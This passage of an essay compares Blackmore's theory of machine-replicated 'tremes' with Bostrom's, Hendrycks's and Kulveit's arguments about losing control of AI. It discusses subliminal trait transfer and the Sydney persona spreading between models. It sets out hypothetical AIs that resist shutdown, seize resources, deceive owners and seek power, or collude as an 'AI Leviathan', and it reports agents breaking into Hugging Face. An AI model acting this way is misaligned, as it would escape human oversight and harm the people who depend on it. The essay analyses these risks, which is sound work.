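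If traits could spread widely like this, people might lose some control over what they pass from one model to the next, because they would not find the trait by reading the data. But Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile. They trained student models on 10,000 examples each, mostly with LoRA, a method that saves computation by training a small add-on instead of the model's original weights. The effect was strongest with an add-on of intermediate size and disappeared when they retrained all the weights.

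The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation. In one setting, 8.9% of a student's answers mentioned wolves before training. After training, the figure was 50.4% when the test used the same system prompt as the training, and 12.9% when the test used none. These results come from models whose weights are public. Cloud and colleagues had also found the effect in OpenAI's models, but Nief and colleagues could not examine it in those models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning works.

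Subliminal learning is a form of copying that can get past a human filter, but researchers chose the trait, generated the data and decided which model to train on it. A liking for wolves also did not make further copying more likely. To behave as a treme, the trait would have to affect which models or data other machines copied next, over many rounds.

### Search engines, spam and worms

Blackmore's own examples come from the open Internet, where no researcher chooses the starting conditions. Search engines copy and select, but Blackmore wrote in 2010 that the results depend on "myriad previous searches and link structures". People typed many of those searches and made many of the links, so the engine's results partly repeat human choices.

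Automatically generated spam is a better candidate. In the comments on her essay, Ilya Nosyrev pointed out that an irrelevant page can reach the top of the search results if its keywords and structure suit the ranking program. He added that even a fragment of text generated by accident could do so. One machine would then have produced the variation and another would have selected it, for a feature of no use to readers. But ranking a page highly does not copy it. The example would meet Blackmore's definition if programs used the successful pages as the starting point for new ones, and she gave no evidence of how often that happened.

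Abandoned worms copy themselves without their makers, and some spread better than others because of how they work. But most do not mutate, as Boudry and Friederich noted of computer viruses. People can fail to control a worm that spreads unchanged, but it won't adapt to their countermeasures.

### The demand for more computers

Blackmore also points to the growth of computing, since she thinks tremes use people to build the machines that copy them. In her 2010 essay, she suggested that our ecological troubles may not be mainly our fault and may result from the arrival of a third replicator. She expected the new machines to spread over the planet as humans had, but faster.

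Companies have kept building data centres, as Blackmore expected, but ordinary demand would also lead them to do so. People pay for films, search and AI models, and companies build the machines to earn that money. Strong demand for these services doesn't support her explanation over the ordinary one, because she also thinks tremes get their hardware by giving people what they want. Both explanations predict more computers for as long as people like what computers do.

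The predictions differ for information that nobody wants. If demand explains the growth, such information should lose storage and processing power once the people paying for them notice the cost. If tremes are driving the growth, some of it should keep gaining resources anyway, and the variants whose features make machines most likely to copy them should gain the most.

Testing this would require records of which programs and data descend from which, like those Winfield's laboratory kept for its dances. Researchers could then check whether some variants spread faster than others that are equally useful to people. They could also measure what share of computing power goes to information that only machines copy, vary and select, the figure Blackmore asked for in 2010. If that share kept rising while people used the information less, ordinary demand would be a poor explanation for the rise.

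## How her view compares with Bostrom's and other arguments about loss of control

Blackmore and the philosopher Nick Bostrom both attended a conference in Cologne in October 2014, where she spoke about tremes. Bostrom, then at Oxford, had just published *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of machines that think far better than people. She doesn't name him in her abstract, but she ends it by rejecting a picture much like his, in which clever people design better and better machines until these "reach a singularity". In 2015 the two talked with the host Bas Heijne on Dutch public television, in an episode of *De Volmaakte Mens* ("The Perfect Human Being") about humans and machines. Blackmore lists the episode among her work on tremes.

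In a *Guardian* article of September 2015, which Adom Online reproduced, Blackmore wrote of Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, that "they have all mistaken the threat". All three had called for ethical controls on AI. She mentions Bostrom separately, as someone who wants to give a superintelligence goals compatible with human survival, but her objection applies to him just as much. Hassabis thought there were decades left to settle the ethics, but Blackmore answered that we should worry now about the hardware, software and data that people add every day.

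She thought it "likely if not inevitable" that the evolving system would become highly intelligent, much as brains had, but she rejected the idea that anyone would design this intelligence and choose its goals.

### Bostrom's argument about goals

Bostrom's case rests on two claims from *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The first, his orthogonality thesis, is that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit on what its final goal could be, meaning the thing it wants for its own sake. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to reach an end. A highly intelligent machine might have calculating the decimals of pi as its only final goal. The thesis is about what is possible, but Bostrom also thinks such a machine would probably be easier to build than one with human values.

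The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal. Bostrom lists five: staying in existence, keeping the same final goal, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. A machine that calculates pi would produce fewer digits if someone switched it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to acquire matter and energy for more computers, including the matter in people's bodies and the energy they use. Even a modest goal may not prevent this. A machine told to make 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check that it had made 32.

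Such a machine might cooperate with people for as long as that produced more digits, and destroy them as soon as doing so would produce more, so its earlier good behaviour would be poor evidence of safety. Loss of control, in Bostrom's sense, means people can no longer stop or redirect a particular agent. His argument is strongest for a superintelligence with no rivals, and he concedes that competition between several would complicate it in ways nobody fully understands.

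Bostrom contrasts AI with an intelligent alien. Because the alien would have evolved, it would not be surprising if it cared about food, injury or its offspring, whereas an artificial mind need not care about any of them. Blackmore rejects this contrast. In her 2015 Edge essay, she complained that AI researchers accept that evolution shaped human motives but still see themselves as the intelligent designers of machines' motives. For her, the "ultimate motivation" behind technology is the spread of replicating information. If she is right, machines should be more like the alien than Bostrom expects.

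Both arguments predict machines that use more and more resources and are hard to switch off. Bostrom's machine resists being switched off because it has worked out that this would stop it from reaching its goal. Blackmore's account doesn't require such reasoning, because programs that people find easy to delete become rarer. Bostrom's agent would also protect its final goal from change, whereas in Blackmore's account evolution would replace any goal with one that spread better.

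| | Blackmore | Bostrom (2012) |
|---|---|---|
| What escapes control | A worldwide system of evolving information | A superintelligent agent |
| Mechanism | Machines copy, vary and select information, and people keep supplying the hardware | The agent seeks survival and resources because they help it reach its goal |
| High intelligence needed? | No, though she expects it to evolve | Yes |
| Goals needed? | No | Yes, but almost any goal will do |
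| When | Gradually; by 2015 she thought it was already happening | After someone builds such an agent, perhaps suddenly |
| Harm | People lose their independence, and machines consume ever more of the planet's resources | The agent takes what people need and may kill them |
| Possible remedy | Giving up the technology, which she expects people to refuse | Giving the agent suitable goals before it becomes powerful |

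### Whether an evolving system can have human values

Blackmore thinks Bostrom's remedy cannot work, because replicators "cannot care". One could reply that nobody is trying to give values to the whole system. Companies train particular models, test them and decide which to release, so a model can have something like values even if the network around it has none. Her objection applied better to search engines in 2015 than it does to a language model trained to refuse certain requests.

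A system can also serve people without caring about them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, use "alignment" to mean the degree to which a system satisfies what people want, and they apply it to economies and states as well as AI models. In their example, no market cares whether anyone gets a cup of coffee, but people in rich countries can reliably buy one because they have money to spend and farmers, hauliers and baristas want to earn some. So "they cannot care" doesn't imply that people can't make the system work for them, but people need some way to reward what they want and stop what they don't.

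Blackmore's argument is stronger if she means that good values in every model would not be enough to make the whole system good. Hendrycks (2023) argues for this at length in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He cites the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which neighbourhoods can become highly segregated even though every resident wants some diversity. Fishing crews can likewise empty a sea even though none of them wants to. A group of AIs, each with an acceptable goal, might also produce a bad outcome together, and retraining any one of them would not help. But a quota can help prevent overfishing without anyone having to give the fishery values, and rules for a group of AIs might work in the same way.

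### Bostrom on undirected evolution

Blackmore's and Bostrom's views are closer than the *Guardian* article suggests. In 2002, six years before Blackmore's TED talk, Bostrom listed the erosion of human values by "evolutionary development" among the risks to humanity's future, in a passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote. He developed the idea in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), which argues against the belief that evolution, whether biological, memetic or technological, will keep producing good outcomes. The paper does not cite Blackmore.

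Bostrom imagines "uploads", people whose minds run on computers and who can copy themselves. Some start using specialised programs to do their arithmetic, then to do their writing, and finally to make their decisions. Uploads who hand over more of their thinking get more done, so they displace those who prefer to think for themselves. The result could be a rich and very advanced society in which nobody is conscious. In a second scenario, the workers remain conscious but do only dull, repetitive work. Bostrom claims only that we have no strong reason to rule out either scenario.

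Bostrom calls beings that are conscious and enjoy things for their own sake "eudaemonic" agents. He points out that they could lose to their rivals without dying out. Suppose, to use invented figures, that both groups start with equal wealth, and that the eudaemonic agents' wealth grows by 2% a year while their rivals' grows by 10%. After 100 years the eudaemonic agents are about seven times as rich as when they started, but they hold only about 0.05% of the two groups' combined wealth.

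Bostrom considers two ways of preventing this. The first is to stop the rivals from arising, since error-correcting codes could make accidental mutations negligible and encryption could ensure that almost any random change destroyed the program. But new kinds of agent would still arise when uploads learned new skills or combined old modules in new ways, which is how Blackmore expects machines to produce variation. Bostrom therefore prefers the second way, which is to change which agents do well by taxing the outsourcing of mental work and subsidising eudaemonic agents.

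In the example, moving about 3.6% of the rivals' wealth to the eudaemonic agents each year would keep the two shares equal. Total wealth would then grow by 6% a year. A second country containing only rivals would grow by 10% a year. If both countries started equally rich, the second would be about 41 times as rich as the first after 100 years. For this reason Bostrom argues that only a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the top, could control evolution. It could be a world government, a stable alliance or even a shared moral code that enforced itself. He warns that a singleton could also make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

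Bostrom's view contradicts Blackmore's 2010 claim that nobody can gain control over a vast process from the inside. His singleton would be inside the process, and he sees no fundamental principle that rules out such control. He seems right that it is possible, but by his own account it would take a single authority with power over what reproduces everywhere, and no such authority exists. Without one, both expect competition to decide the outcome, although Bostrom regards this as a failure of coordination and Blackmore regards it as unavoidable.

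### Natural selection among AI companies

Hendrycks applies the evolutionary argument to AI systems that companies might soon use. His conditions for natural selection, which he takes from the biologist Richard Lewontin, are easier to meet than Blackmore's because later individuals need only resemble earlier ones. A new model counts as resembling an old one if its developers reused the old design or training data, even if the old model itself was not copied. His argument therefore does not require a third replicator, and John Wilkins's objection to replicators does not apply to it.

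Hendrycks cites *The Meme Machine* as an example of applying Darwinism to ideas, but he cites none of Blackmore's writing on machine replicators. The similarity between their conclusions is therefore not evidence that he got his from her.

Hendrycks's main example is of two companies, one that tells its AI agent not to break the law and another that tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options, so it will do better whenever an undetected crime would help it, and other companies will copy what succeeds. Hendrycks expects many rounds of this to favour agents that deceive people and seek power. People lose control, in his sense, when they no longer decide what later generations of AI are like.

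Boudry and Friederich replied that people still choose which systems to keep, as breeders do. Hendrycks had anticipated this reply. He argues that a company under pressure chooses whatever keeps it competitive, so its choice is a form of natural selection, and that "nearly all industrial AI development" proceeds this way. He is right that someone can hold the power to choose and have little real choice. But safety does not always make a company less competitive, as Boudry and Friederich's example of aviation showed. Hendrycks also praises American aviation, because regulators must approve each new design and deaths fell by 95% in 20 years. He worries, however, that AI would need its rules before any accidents happen, whereas aviation's rules came after crashes.

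The word "selfish" is also a problem. Hendrycks uses it for behaviour that spreads an AI's information at people's expense, whether or not the AI intends it, and his examples include an AI that takes someone's job. A power loom was selfish in that sense too, and it is easy to believe that successful AIs will be. It is much harder to show that they will deceive their owners or seize power, and Hendrycks says in his appendix that selfishness does not entail seeking power or even self-preservation. The example of the two companies supports the alarming conclusion better than the general argument does, but it depends on how often crimes go undetected.

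Hendrycks also criticizes Bostrom, arguing that a machine obsessed with paperclips would do badly among rivals that did not waste effort on them. But in Bostrom's theory, a clever enough machine would see that it had to survive first and would put off making paperclips until it had won, so competition would hide its goal without removing it.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of control in which people lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state. It requires neither a rebellious machine nor natural selection among AIs. People steer these systems partly on purpose, when they vote or choose what to buy. They also have influence because all three systems have always depended on them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%.

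If AI does the work, people earn less and matter less to businesses as customers. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to voters. It could replace lost wages with payments to everyone, but citizens would then depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes. People might still become richer for a time while their share of economic power shrank, as in the example of the eudaemonic agents. In the worst case, they could no longer afford land, energy or food.

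Kulveit and colleagues come closest to Blackmore when they discuss culture. They treat ideas and practices as variants that compete to spread. Every variant so far has needed human hosts, and one that ruined its hosts tended to disappear with them. Once AI systems can "create, spread, and select" cultural products, that limit weakens, because a destructive ideology could go on spreading among machines. Creating, spreading and selecting are nearly the same as Blackmore's three processes, but Kulveit and colleagues do not cite her and draw instead on Boyd and Richerson's work on cultural evolution. They also explain more clearly than she does why information copied by machines could be worse for people than memes.

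Their example is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users' posts of their conversations with it and newspaper articles about it entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model, Llama 3.1. Text had carried something of Sydney from one model to another, but people had done much of the copying because they found it entertaining. Sydney is therefore a partial case at best, and people could still select against it. AI companies now usually adjust their public models to suppress it.

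One weakness of the argument is that it treats dependence as almost the only thing that keeps institutions loyal. Norway earns a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, probably because its institutions were strong before the money came. But Norway still needs its citizens to work, so it does not show what happens when a state hardly needs them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies another weakness in such scenarios, the assumption that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose power. That assumption needs defending because building AI takes chip factories, power stations, investors and paying customers, and a society in which most people had lost their incomes might not keep supplying them.

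Even so, competition explains better than Blackmore's appeal to temptation why people might fail to hold back. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a company that held back would lose business to one that didn't, and a country that held back could fall behind its rivals. Stronger willpower would not help with this problem, though it would help people resist the temptation Blackmore describes.

### Remedies and the calls to slow down

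Blackmore has proposed no remedy of her own, and her notes on the 2023 Memelab record no conclusion about whether people could intervene.

Hendrycks suggests, among other things, an "AI Leviathan", a group of AIs that would band together against any one that tried to seize power. It would work only while no single AI was stronger than all the others combined, and he admits that the group might collude against people. He also wants companies and governments to cooperate so closely that the pressure to compete disappears, an arrangement similar to Bostrom's singleton.

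Kulveit and colleagues suggest first measuring the problem by tracking AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much popular content people still create. These figures would show whether people were losing influence, which matters more for policy than whether tremes exist, a question the figures would not settle. Kulveit and colleagues would also require human oversight of critical decisions and tax the revenue from AI. They expect such rules to be stopgaps, because the more profit a rule costs companies, the more reason they have to evade it. They write that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

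In September 2026, two of the people with the most influence over the pace of AI asked for it to slow. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said much the same later that day, according to FQxI's *Could AI Become Conscious?*. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier. Amodei's essay was mainly about practical questions of control, such as who may inspect the models and how fast companies may improve them.

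Blackmore's 2015 prediction was about the people who use the technology, so these calls do not refute it. Amodei and Altman sell the technology, and they give up little by making a public appeal until one of them forgoes a product that customers want. But the appeals count against the idea that nobody inside the process can even try to steer it. Whether the attempt can succeed depends on the problem Bostrom described in 2004. If two companies slow down alone, they lose customers to the rest, so each has reason to wait for a rule that binds everyone.

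A slowdown of this kind would also help less with tremes than with Bostrom's superintelligence. It would delay more capable models and leave more time to test their goals, but it would not limit how many copies of existing models people run or how much of the choosing they leave to machines.
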